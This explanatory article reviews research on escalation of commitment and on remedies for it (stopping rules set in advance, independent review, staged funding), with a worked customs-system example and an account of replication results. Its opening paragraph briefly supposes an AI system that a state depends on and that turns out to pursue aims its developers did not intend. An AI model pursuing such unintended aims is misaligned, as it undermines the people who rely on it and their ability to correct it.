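# Abandonment criteria set in advance and independent review as remedies for escalation of commitment

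## What is escalation of commitment, and when is persistence a mistake?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing an investment of money, time, effort or lives in a failing course of action when the evidence favours stopping. De-escalation means reducing that commitment, by abandoning the course of action or changing it substantially. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea of escalation to research in 1976 with an experiment on how students divided a company's budget, and researchers have since looked for it in business, gambling, medicine and war. Most proposed remedies change who decides, when, or under what rule, rather than the decision-maker's character. They could also matter for AI, because a state may come to depend on an AI system and then find signs that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

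Not all researchers use the term this narrowly. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) defines it as continued commitment to an initial choice despite increasingly negative outcomes. By that definition, a drug company that continues after a failed trial is escalating even if continuing is the right decision. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* uses both senses, describing escalation as irrational by definition but the act of escalating as not necessarily irrational, since that depends on the reason for it. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing remedies because persistence that the evidence supports doesn't need a remedy.

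A sunk cost is money, time or lives already spent that cannot be recovered. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines the sunk-cost effect as the tendency of such investments to influence a person's decisions. The effect is one possible reason for escalating, but either can occur without the other. A manager who keeps funding a failing product out of overconfidence, without considering what it has already cost, escalates without any sunk-cost effect. Someone who drives through a snowstorm to a concert because the ticket was expensive shows the sunk-cost effect, though there is no failing project. *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) mentions a case of both, in which doctors continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start in another patient with identical symptoms.

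### The forward-looking test

Whether to continue depends only on what is still to come. Some notation:

- B is the expected future benefit of continuing.
- C is the future cost of continuing.
- V is what stopping now would yield.
- S is the sum already spent.

The test is to continue only if B − C > V.

Suppose a government agency has spent $80 million on a new customs computer system, and finishing it will cost another $30 million. A working system would be worth $100 million, and the engineers put the chance of getting one at 40%, so the expected benefit of finishing is $40 million. If the agency stops today, it can move staff and equipment to other work worth $5 million. Finishing has an expected net benefit of $10 million, which is more than $5 million, so the agency should finish the system. It should do so even though the project as a whole is a bad investment, since the agency will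 have paid $110 million for something worth at most $100 million.

Including the $80 million already spent does not change the comparison. Continuing then yields 40 − 30 − 80 = −70 and stopping yields 5 − 80 = −75, so continuing is still better by $5 million. In general, (B − C − S) − (V − S) = B − C − V, so the sum already spent, S, cancels out whatever its size.

If poor test results lower the chance of success to 25%, B falls to $25 million, continuing yields 25 − 30 = −5, and the agency should stop. The break-even chance is 35%. A false stop is ending a project that should continue. If the agency stops when the chance is 40%, it loses $5 million in expectation. A false continuation is continuing a project that should end. If the agency continues at 25%, it loses $10 million in expectation. Both errors are judged by the evidence available at the time, so continuing at 40% is the right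 decision even if the system then fails, which is still the more likely outcome.

Past spending can still matter indirectly. It is probably why finishing costs $30 million rather than $110 million, and the project's record so far is the best evidence for the 40% figure. But C and B already reflect these effects, so the mistake is to count S as well.

V needs as careful an estimate as B. It has to include the value of the fallback, the system or method the agency would use if it dropped the present one. If the old customs system still runs, stopping does little harm. If the agency has already dismantled it and the ports would come to a halt, V could be far below zero, and then finishing the new system is right even at 25%. Making these estimates is harder than doing the arithmetic, particularly when they come from the project's sponsor, the person or office that started or championed it.

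### Staw's experiment

Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois a business case in which each played the financial officer of a company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million to put into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Participants in the high-responsibility condition chose the division themselves, while those in the low-responsibility condition learned that another financial officer had already chosen.

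Participants then saw five years of financial results. Some saw that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the rest saw the reverse. Each participant then divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

The task has no agreed right answer, since a participant might reasonably think that the struggling division needs the money more. The argument therefore depends on comparing the two levels of responsibility. Participants in both conditions saw the same figures, so the figures alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

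Staw found that participants who had chosen a division themselves later allocated more to it than participants who had inherited the choice, by about half a standard deviation (0.49). Participants also gave more to the earlier choice after bad results than after good ones. Being responsible for a choice that had failed raised the allocation by more than these two separate effects would predict. This interaction was statistically the weakest of the three results, but Staw's explanation depends on it.

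### Why people might escalate

Self-justification is one explanation for why people invest more in a failing course of action when they chose it themselves. They can admit the mistake or invest more in the hope that eventual success will vindicate their choice, whereas someone who inherited the failure has no choice to vindicate. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) traces a rival explanation of the same data to 2009 work by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. People who choose for themselves pick the option they prefer and may simply go on preferring it, while a group that inherits a choice includes people who never liked it. In the 2009 experiments, preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found the effect of preference too small to explain all of it, so the dispute is open.

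People may also escalate because their beliefs lag behind the evidence. An agency that still believes the 40% estimate after test results that warrant 25% will apply the forward-looking test correctly and reach the wrong answer, even if it ignores the lost $80 million. Teaching it to disregard sunk costs would not correct this error. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, examined one possible cause, that people who have had bad news about a decision search for further information, or weigh it, in a biased way.

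Risk-seeking after losses is a different mechanism. In the customs system example, with a 25% chance of success, stopping locks in an overall loss of $75 million. Continuing offers a one-in-four chance of ending only $10 million down and a three-in-four chance of ending $110 million down, for a worse average loss of $85 million. Under Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. The additional loss from $75 million to $110 million therefore feels smaller than it is, and the chance of getting back nearly to zero looks attractive. Someone whose sensitivity to losses falls steeply enough will take the gamble. This mechanism only affects people who still count the $80 million already spent. Someone who ignores that spending sees a choice between a sure gain of $5 million and a poor bet. The evidence on framing is thin.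 In the card-game experiments of *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, players kept betting more often when the game presented outcomes as losses, but Schoorman and colleagues found in 1994 that framing mattered in hypothetical investment scenarios only when participants had little other information.

The last main explanation is fear for one's reputation. A leader who reverses a decision may look inconsistent or weak, and this fear has some basis. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had escalated than to people who had not. A sponsor who persists for this reason may be reasoning soundly, because stopping damages the sponsor's reputation but harms the organisation much less. The two therefore reach different answers when they apply the forward-looking test.

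### The replication record

Staw's result has not replicated cleanly. Białek and colleagues repeated his task with 365 Polish speakers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. They found no effect of responsibility (p = 0.83) and no interaction (p = 0.70). Participants gave more to whichever product was doing better. Białek and colleagues describe that last finding as consistent with Staw, but the original statistics, which Dhanda and colleagues reproduce, show that Staw's participants gave more after failure.

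They made two changes to Staw's procedure, translating the materials into Polish and dropping a step in which responsible participants wrote a short justification of their first choice. They dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis does not mention written justification, and because writing improves memory, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Those reasons are fair, but if self-justification is the mechanism, writing down one's reasons plausibly helps create the commitment. The omission therefore makes the null result somewhat less damaging to Staw's hypothesis than it looks.

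Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) asked whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists their results as mixed in its replication atlas entry on Staw's 1976 paper, *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*.

The closest repetition is the one by Dhanda and colleagues, who preregistered it, meaning that they filed their plan before collecting data. They recruited 403 Americans online and excluded three who had not completed the task, which left 400. The average sums that participants gave to the earlier choice, out of $20 million, were these:

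| Results of the earlier choice | Participant made the choice | Participant inherited the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

The responsibility effect was 0.41 standard deviations, close to Staw's 0.49. The effect of results was the reverse of Staw's, and there was no detectable interaction between responsibility and results (p = 0.27). Dhanda and colleagues count this as partial support. They also read the responsibility effect as evidence of self-justification, which seems generous. Responsible participants gave $1.4 million more to a failing division than other participants did, but they also gave $2.5 million more to a succeeding one, where they had nothing to justify. A lasting preference for one's own choice fits that pattern at least as well. Even responsible participants moved most of the money away from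 a failing division.

In another experiment in the same paper, 568 people imagined a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon, a scenario from a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong. Whether they had started the bet or taken it over from a friend made no difference to their willingness to continue. Older attempts to find Staw's effect also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, one that did not find it in a marketing task, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants.

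Experiments with real money support Staw somewhat better. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, 51 people each played 100 rounds of a poker-like game against a computer, with a bonus of up to €7.80. They were more likely to keep betting after bets they had placed themselves than after bets the computer had placed for them. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the initial investment. This is the closest result to Staw's interaction in the later research.

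*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) points out that the common advice to hand the next decision to a second person rests on the self-justification account. If personal responsibility has a modest effect that varies with the task, the gain from changing decision-makers should also be modest and unreliable. In the 2025 figures, participants who inherited a choice gave less to it whether it was failing or succeeding, and in the card game, players without personal responsibility were more likely to quit too early. So a change of decision-maker could reduce false continuations but add false stops. However, these experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and no participant's career depended on the outcome. A minister who has publicly championed a programme for five years may have a far stronger need to justify it than a student with a hypothetical budget, and laboratory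 results cannot establish how much stronger.

### Three remedies

Under a stopping rule, also called an abandonment criterion, an organisation decides in advance to end a project if it has not reached a given result by a given date. The rule mainly counters slow updating, because people decide what counts as bad news before they have any to explain away. A public rule may also make reputation a reason to stop, because continuing would look inconsistent. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* includes publicly stated limits among the pressures to abandon a project. How much a rule binds depends on the default, meaning whether the project continues or lapses if nobody decides, and on whether anyone holds an override, a formal power to continue the project despite the rule.

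Independent review is evaluation by people who did not sponsor the project and do not answer to its sponsors. It is meant to counter self-justification and fear for one's reputation, since the reviewers have no earlier choice of their own to defend.

Staged funding releases resources in instalments, each of which needs a new decision. It is meant to counter risk-seeking after losses by limiting how much can be lost before somebody has to decide again. Each decision applies the forward-looking test of whether the next instalment is worth committing.

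## Do stopping rules set in advance make people stop?

A stopping rule defines failure before the results arrive, which makes a bad result harder to excuse. In the customs example, suppose the new system handles 70% of trial declarations correctly. If nobody has written down a standard, the sponsor can argue that 70% is respectable for a first trial, or that the test data were unusually messy. If the agency has already required 90% by the end of June, the sponsor can still make both arguments, but only as reasons to break the rule. The sponsor can also dispute the measurement or ask for another month, though a more completely specified rule leaves less room for this.

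### The parts of a stopping rule

A complete rule has six parts, shown here for the customs system:

- The indicator is the result that counts, such as the share of trial declarations that the system handles correctly.
- The threshold is the level below which the project ends, here 90%.
- The date is when the result is due, here 30 June.
- The measurer is whoever produces the figure, for instance the national audit office rather than the project team.
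- The default might be that funding lapses on 1 July, or that it carries on.
- The override might belong to the finance minister, on condition of giving written reasons.

A rule with only the first three parts is weak. If funding continues until somebody cancels the project, a missed threshold only starts a discussion, and the sponsor will take part in it.

The threshold should follow from the forward-looking test. Finishing the customs system was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 35%, so the agency wants a trial whose result will move its estimate clearly to one side of 35% or the other. Suppose that a system that is going to work passes the June trial 80% of the time, and one that is going to fail passes 30% of the time. The agency starts from a 40% chance of success. By Bayes' rule:

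- After a pass, the chance is (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64%.
- After a fail, the chance is (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 16%.

So stopping after a fail and continuing after a pass is what the forward-looking test would recommend anyway. If the trial costs nothing and comes before the agency spends the remaining $30 million, following the rule is worth a good deal. Half the time the system passes, and finishing it yields 64 − 30 = $34 million. Half the time it fails, and stopping yields $5 million. The average is $19.5 million, against $10 million for finishing the system whatever the trial shows. (Clinical trials use statistical versions of such rules, which allow for repeated looks at the data.)

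The rule goes wrong when the trial fails for a reason unrelated to the system. If a power cut ruins the trial, the chance of success is still 40%, and stopping would be a false stop with an expected cost of $5 million. An override exists for cases like this, but it is also the first thing the sponsor of a failing system will try to use, since there is nearly always some similar mishap to blame. Pala, Vriens and Vennix object more broadly, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, that a stopping condition fixed in advance hinders decision-makers from diagnosing problems along the way.

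### Minimum targets and five other techniques

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of reducing escalation in one experiment. Participants made an investment decision, received bad results and then decided how much more to allocate. Groups received different instructions. The descriptions and results below follow the account by Pala and colleagues.

| Technique | What participants did or learned | Allocation after bad results |
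| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum targets | They outlined minimum target levels; missing these would lead to a change of policy | Lower |
| Threat reduction | They had less cause to worry about justifying themselves | Lower |
| Accountability for process | Others would evaluate how well they went about deciding | Lower |
| Accountability for outcome | Others would evaluate how well their first investment turned out | Higher |
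| Thorough decision making | They wrote out the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction |
| Self-diagnosticity | They learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their abilities | No reduction |

The techniques in the first and fifth rows were both meant to make people decide more accurately. A general instruction to think hard had no effect, but naming a level of failure in advance reduced the later allocation. Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need somebody to point them to the right elements of a decision. The two kinds of accountability had opposite effects, which fits self-justification, since people whom others will judge on results have more to defend.

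Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, tried to replicate the accountability effect in two experiments and found no effect in either. In the first, they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. In the second, they made the accountability instructions stronger than in the original and recruited a larger sample.

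A smaller experiment points weakly the other way, though it does little to offset two larger and more direct failures. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek had students act as a manager mentoring a trainee who was doing badly, with eight occasions to keep, dismiss or transfer the trainee. They analysed data from 76 participants. One group had not chosen the trainee, a second had, and a third had chosen the trainee and also expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts. The second group persisted longest. However, the tests that reached statistical significance either pooled the accountable group with the group that had made no choice or assumed a particular ranking of all three, so some of the apparent effect of accountability may come from the group that had made no choice. The clearer finding was that participants who expected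 to explain themselves were less inclined to seek out flattering news about the trainee.

In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested two recommended remedies in a working organisation rather than a laboratory. They found no support for threat reduction, or lowering the risk that a failed project poses to the manager, but conditional support for separating the first decision from the later one.

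Nobody appears to have repeated the minimum-target part of the experiment. The entry for *Deescalation strategies* in FORRT's replication atlas lists only one replication, the failed one on accountability. This doesn't mean the minimum-target result failed to replicate, but it comes from the same experiment as a finding that two careful attempts could not reproduce, so it deserves less confidence than its frequent citation suggests. The better reason to take it seriously is that other researchers have tested targets and limits in different ways.

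### Who should write the rule?

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, so their evidence is among the more relevant to real organisations. The executives showed a strong bias towards staying with a failing new product. Boulding and colleagues then tried five decision aids.

Two of the aids gave the executives better information. One drew attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes, and the other to the opportunity cost of continuing, meaning what the money could earn elsewhere. Neither greatly reduced the bias, nor did having the executives commit at launch to a decision rule they specified themselves. The two most effective aids were having them commit at launch to a rule already set for them and bringing in a new decision-maker at the time of the stop decision. The new decision-maker worked slightly better.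 None of the five aids removed the bias completely.

Boulding and colleagues explained the pattern by arguing that managers distort information to justify what they have already committed to. On this account, more or better information does not help, and the procedures that help are those that rely on it least. A predetermined rule is one such procedure. A self-specified rule should be too, once written, so its failure needs further explanation. Executives who had just decided to launch a product may have been too optimistic to write a rule that the product could plausibly fail.

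Their conclusion about information may be too strong. In an experiment by Pala and colleagues, students played board members who had backed a discount strategy for a supermarket chain and could invest up to €1 million in it. After bad results, students with no aid invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important factors to monitor and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors influenced one another. Only the diagram had a statistically significant effect at the conventional level, though the list fell just short. Information may work better when it directs attention to causes, or students may distort it less than executives do.

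*The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment* (Cheng, Schulz and colleagues, 2003) reports the opposite of Boulding and colleagues' finding on who writes the rule. A hurdle rate is the minimum rate of return that an investment must promise before a company will fund it. The study compared managers who set their own hurdle rate, managers who received one from the organisation, and managers who had none. Self-set hurdle rates significantly reduced escalation, but those set by the organisation did not, which Cheng and colleagues had not expected. The result for minimum targets in the 1992 experiment, which participants also set themselves, is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding.

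| Study | Rule written by the decision-maker | Rule written by someone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simonson and Staw (minimum targets) | Reduced escalation | Not tested |
| Boulding and colleagues (rule for ending a new product) | Little effect | Reduced escalation |
| Cheng and colleagues (hurdle rate) | Reduced escalation | No effect |

The managers who set their own hurdles chose rates significantly above the average return on the investments they already held. A strict hurdle rejects more projects than a lenient one, whoever sets it. If the executives in the 1997 study wrote themselves lenient or vague rules, and the managers in the 2003 study wrote strict ones, the two results would be compatible, and strictness would matter more than authorship. This explanation is a guess. An experimenter could test it by giving each manager in one group a hurdle chosen by a manager in another, so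 that the two groups had equally strict rules and differed only in who wrote them.

An organisation choosing a procedure now would be safer letting the sponsor help draft the rule but giving someone else the final say on the threshold. People do sometimes keep to limits they set themselves, but a sponsor has an obvious interest in a threshold that the project is sure to meet. An outsider can check for this at the start, when it is easy to do.

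People may also be more likely to keep to a limit if others know about it. In 1979 the psychologists Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin compared limits set publicly with limits set privately. Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012), in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software Project Escalation*, summarise earlier research as suggesting that a publicly announced limit on resources makes people less willing to escalate. Reputation is a plausible reason, since anyone who breaks a public limit looks inconsistent. The 1979 experiment also varied whether continuing to invest required an active choice or happened by default, which few later experiments on stopping rules examined.

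### Rules that trigger action and rules that trigger a review

A stopping rule can require an organisation either to stop after a bad result or only to reconsider. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, compared these two kinds of rule in individuals. An implementation intention is a plan, made in advance, of the form "if X happens, I will do Y".

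In the first experiment, 183 people in Hamburg took a general-knowledge test. Each chose one of three strategies for answering and wrote a justification for it, a step known to strengthen commitment. Some then rehearsed a plan. One plan was to switch strategy if feedback was disappointing, and another was to think about how the strategy had been going. During the second half of the test, the screen showed some people a run of successes and others a run of failures. Afterwards, the computer told everyone that their performance in the first half had been mediocre. All of this feedback was false, and the choice of strategy did not affect the score.

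Among participants with no plan, 39% changed strategy after a decline and 32% after an improvement. A general resolution to use only the best strategy hardly changed these figures (39% and 36%). Participants who had planned to switch changed strategy much more often, and at nearly the same rate whether things had been getting worse (58%) or better (57%). Those who had planned to think responded to the trend, with 70% changing strategy after a decline and only 35% after an improvement.

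The automatic rule led more people to stop, but it took no account of good news. If the improvement in the second half had been a real sign of recovery, many of the 57% would have been wrong to stop. The plan to reflect looks better on these numbers, since it led to at least as much stopping when stopping made sense and little extra when it did not. But each group had only about 23 people, and the difference between 58% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

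A requirement to reconsider also depends on the decision-maker having the time and calm to do it. In a second experiment, 48 people at New York University imagined commuting to a new job by a method that kept making them late. They rated how likely they were to change it on a scale from 1 to 7. Without time pressure, the two plans produced nearly the same rating, 4.5 for switching and 4.6 for thinking. When participants had five and a half seconds to answer, the rating was 6.7 among those who had planned to switch and 4.1 among those who had planned to think. The choice was hypothetical, each group had 12 people, and a ministry does not face this kind of time pressure.

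In a pilot study by Henderson and colleagues, people who had planned to switch strategies did so more often than others, but they were no more dissatisfied with their original strategy. The plan apparently changed what they did about bad news without changing how bad they thought it was. A stopping rule might therefore work even on a sponsor who remains convinced that the project is sound.

### Near misses

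A threshold can also make bad news seem less bad. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Some decided whether to launch a new valve and later whether to keep investing in it. Others took over a valve that someone else had launched. Half the students read that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%, and the other half read nothing about a minimum. Everyone then learned that the valve had fallen short of its planned share, with 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two.

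Among students with the rule, 72.6% continued, against 50.8% of those without it. A rule that the product had just failed made people more likely to go on with it. Liang repeated the experiment with a worse product, a floor of 10% and a final share of 9.5%. This time the case stated that the project should end if it missed the floor. The share of students who continued was as follows:

| | With a stopping rule | Without a stopping rule |
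| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% floor, launched the product themselves | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% floor, took over the product | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 25% floor, all | 72.6% | 50.8% |
| 10% floor, launched the product themselves | 65% | 60% |
| 10% floor, took over the product | 56% | 25% |
| 10% floor, all | 60% | 42.9% |

The overall difference in the second experiment was only marginally significant. When Liang pooled the two experiments, the odds of continuing were about two and a half times as high with a rule as without one. Almost all of this increase came from the students who had taken over the product. Those who had launched it themselves mostly continued either way, with no significant difference between those who had a rule and those who didn't. An organisation that gives a new decision-maker a stopping rule could therefore lose much of the benefit of changing decision-makers when the result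 is a near miss.

Liang explains this by the goal-gradient effect, the tendency to try harder as a goal gets closer, which Clark Hull first described in the 1930s in rats running towards food. A minimum of 25% gives people a second goal, easier than the product's original target, and they attend to whichever looks within reach. A share of 23.75% is clearly disappointing compared with the original target but close to the minimum. The students' ratings fit this account. Those with a rule judged the product's performance less negatively. Among students who had taken over the product, those with a rule also thought its objectives more attainable (5.6 against 4.5 on a nine-point scale).

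At least part of the result could have a less psychological explanation, which is that students learned something about the company from the floor. Those who knew that management would accept 25% could reasonably infer that 23.75% was not a disaster, whereas students without a rule had only the missed plan to go by. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to tell both groups that 25% was an acceptable share, but make it a stopping rule for only one.

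The finding is limited to near misses. In both experiments the product fell short of its floor by exactly 5% of the floor's value, and Liang did not establish how close a miss must be for the effect to appear. Older work suggests that the effect fades as the miss grows. According to Liang, Kernan and Lord found in 1989 that people with explicit goals increased their commitment as feedback went from mildly to moderately bad but reduced it when feedback was very bad. Liang also cites a 2012 study by Lee and colleagues as showing that a very difficult goal can reduce escalation in software projects. Distance from the threshold might also explain why the predetermined rule helped the executives in 1997, although Liang adapted the case partly from that study. Another difference is that those executives committed themselves to the rule at launch, while Liang's students read it as a fact about the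 company.

How much a near miss matters depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold is at break-even, where continuing and stopping are worth the same, continuing just below it is a small mistake. In the customs example, continuing at a 33% chance of success is $2 million worse in expectation than stopping. But if a sponsor has talked the agency into a lenient threshold of 20%, a near miss might mean a 19% chance. Continuing would then yield an expected $19 million − $30 million = −$11 million, which is $16 million worse than stopping. The loss from forgiving the miss adds to the loss from the lenient threshold. An agency that expects people to forgive small misses could set the threshold somewhat above break-even, but if it then enforced the rule strictly, it would stop some projects worth continuing.

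The stopping rule in Liang's experiments was also weak by the standard of the six parts. It had an indicator and a threshold, but students could continue without asking permission or giving a reason, and the money did not lapse, so the rule was closer to advice. None of the experiments with stopping rules compared this kind of rule with one that ends the funding unless a named person overrides it in writing, which an organisation worried about escalation would presumably prefer. Evidence from companies may be slow to come. In a 2014 study of new-product teams by Sarangee and colleagues, which Liang cites, no team reported using a stopping rule to reduce escalation.

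## Do people other than the sponsors judge a failing project better?

When Boulding and colleagues tested five aids on executives with a failing product, bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better than the other four. A newcomer could read the evidence more accurately than the sponsor, or could care less about the project and stop more often whatever the evidence shows. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with most escalation experiments, which use only failing projects, where stopping is always right.

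The difference matters when some projects deserve to continue. In the customs example, the trial is equally likely to end in a pass or a fail. Finishing the system yields $34 million after a pass and −$14 million (16 − 30) after a fail, while stopping yields $5 million. A stubborn sponsor who always finishes the system averages $10 million. A newcomer who always stops averages $5 million, and one who tosses a coin averages $7.5 million. To beat the stubborn sponsor, the newcomer has to choose correctly more than about 60% of the time after both passes and fails. A newcomer who chooses correctly 80% of the time averages $14.7 million.

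### Less commitment or better judgement?

Dhanda and colleagues are among the few who tested successes as well as failures. They found that newcomers gave less to the earlier choice than people who had made it themselves, whether it was failing or succeeding, and responded no more strongly to the results. The newcomers seem to have been less attached to the choice rather than better at judging it.

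An experiment with a real task had similar results. Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, asked business students to circle a target share of the letter "a" in a passage within one minute. The students were grouped in trios that shared a target. One student set it, a second received it from the experimenters, and a third took it over from a predecessor who had missed it. Students who missed the target, and those who inherited it, then said how they would divide two more minutes between the old target and a new task, circling the letter "i". Across 31 trios, students who set the target gave it 71% of the time, those who received it gave 60%, and those who inherited it gave 51%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant.

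A second experiment with 30 trios produced the same order. Students' ratings of how responsible they felt did not predict their willingness to continue, so Lee, Keil and colleagues attribute the effect to the pull of one's own goal rather than to self-justification. But the task does not show who judged better. Progress from the first minute counted towards the old target, so sticking with it may have been sensible. The 51% figure also looks more like an even split between two unfamiliar tasks than a judgement about the old one.

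Dunegan and colleagues used a scenario in which continuing was clearly a bad bet. They asked 123 employees of an international engineering firm to imagine that their division had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000 when the customer began to favour a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 offered a 20% chance of earning back the full $100,000, an average return of $20,000. Half the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the original decision either as good judgement or as poor judgement. The numbers who chose to continue were as follows:

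| | Original decision praised | Original decision criticised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee had authorised it | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Predecessor had authorised it | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, newcomers continued about as often as the people they replaced (45% against 50%). Replacing the original manager would have helped in a firm that excuses bad results, but might have done harm in one that blames people for them. Dunegan and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the original managers and presenting losses to them bluntly. Four groups of about 30 people are weak support for that advice, especially as the wording of the options changed along with the feedback. The study is still a useful warning that a newcomer's advantage depends on how the organisation treats the person already in charge.

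### Newcomers who already believe in the project

Some newcomers judge a failing project no better than the people who chose it. In *Preference-based escalation*, the 2009 paper behind the preference explanation, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey divided people who had inherited a choice by whether they liked it. Those who liked it reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had made the choice themselves. On this account, replacing a decision-maker works to the extent that the replacement would have chosen differently, and a successor promoted from the team that argued for the project would probably have made the same choice.

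The same reasoning suggests that the benefit wears off. A newcomer who decides to continue the project presumably comes to prefer that choice, and so is no longer a newcomer at the next review. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested the remedy directly in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* and got mixed results.

A newcomer can also adopt the optimism of the original plan. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) gave 142 MBA students and middle managers a case about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. Participants in the high-involvement group made the launch decision, were promised rapid promotion if the launch succeeded, and then ran the product. Those in the low-involvement group gave their boss an anonymous opinion of the valve's prospects, spent two years on another project, and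 came back to help decide the product's future.

By then, an analyst's forecast showed that continuing was worth much less than the guaranteed cash from withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. Twenty academic experts who had seen the figures in an earlier version of the case had all chosen to stop. Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 participants who had not supported the launch, or whose forecasts implied that they would not have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) continued.

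They then traced how participants had updated their beliefs and found three effects that did not require guilt or defensiveness. In the case, market share accounted for 70% of the product's financial prospects, the main competitor's response for 22% and market growth for 8%. After the launch, share was far below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct, while growth was above forecast. Participants who started out more optimistic rated the same share and growth figures more favourably. Participants also gave a factor more weight when the news about it seemed good and less when it seemed bad, although nothing in the case justified a change. Finally, their first overall impression directly influenced their new overall judgement, although it had already affected the judgements that went into it.

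Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that escalation can occur without involvement in the first decision, and their data support that. The data give weaker support to their further claim that involvement is not a major cause. Before they controlled for beliefs, involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3, which was statistically significant. Afterwards the figure was about 2.2, which was not (p = 0.12). The estimate hardly changed but became less precise, so involvement may still have a sizeable effect of its own. The experiment also included no complete outsiders, since even the low-involvement group had studied the case for launching the valve. That group fairly represents a common kind of reviewer, the colleague from another department who read the original business case and thought it looked good.

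Sympathy with the predecessor can have a similar effect. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky ran three experiments in which every participant was a newcomer:

- In the first, 55 students took over Staw's company from an earlier participant whose chosen division had done badly. Those told to imagine the predecessor's thoughts and feelings gave that division more money than those told to stay objective (a difference of 0.58 standard deviations).
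- In the second, 54 students wrote about a day in the life of a manager who, they later learned, had hired a disappointing employee. Those who wrote from the manager's point of view gave the employee a better pay rise and more holiday (0.59).
- In the third, 33 economics students first wrote about working either with other people or alone. Those who had written about collaboration then gave more to a stranger's failing choice (0.96), and felt worse about themselves after seeing its results.

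The third result is the most surprising, since economics students learn to ignore sunk costs and the students in this experiment knew nothing about the predecessor. It also comes from the smallest sample. The first two results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04 in both). No group in any of the experiments made the original choice, so the experiments can't show whether a sympathetic newcomer judges as badly as the sponsor or somewhat better. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky recommend true outsiders, and point out that successors in real organisations often share a department or a university with the people they replace.

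### New managers and bad loans

Banks provide evidence from decisions with real money and careers at stake. A bank that has lent to a struggling company can lend more or admit that it will not get all its money back. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). Turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for loan losses (money set aside against loans that may fail) and more write-offs of bad loans.

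New managers evidently behaved differently, but again this does not show that they judged better. A new chief executive has a selfish reason to write off loans quickly, because losses in the first year reflect on the predecessor and make later profits look better. Some of the borrowers whose loans were written off might have recovered. Turnover was also not random, and trouble already visible inside a bank could have led to both the departures and the write-offs. To show that new managers were more accurate, a researcher would have to follow the loans and compare what borrowers eventually repaid under old and new managers.

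Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley (2002) studied an organisation's attempts to limit escalation in commercial lending. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues' summary, changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. McNamara and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, lenders avoided downgrading borrowers when a downgrade would have triggered intervention.

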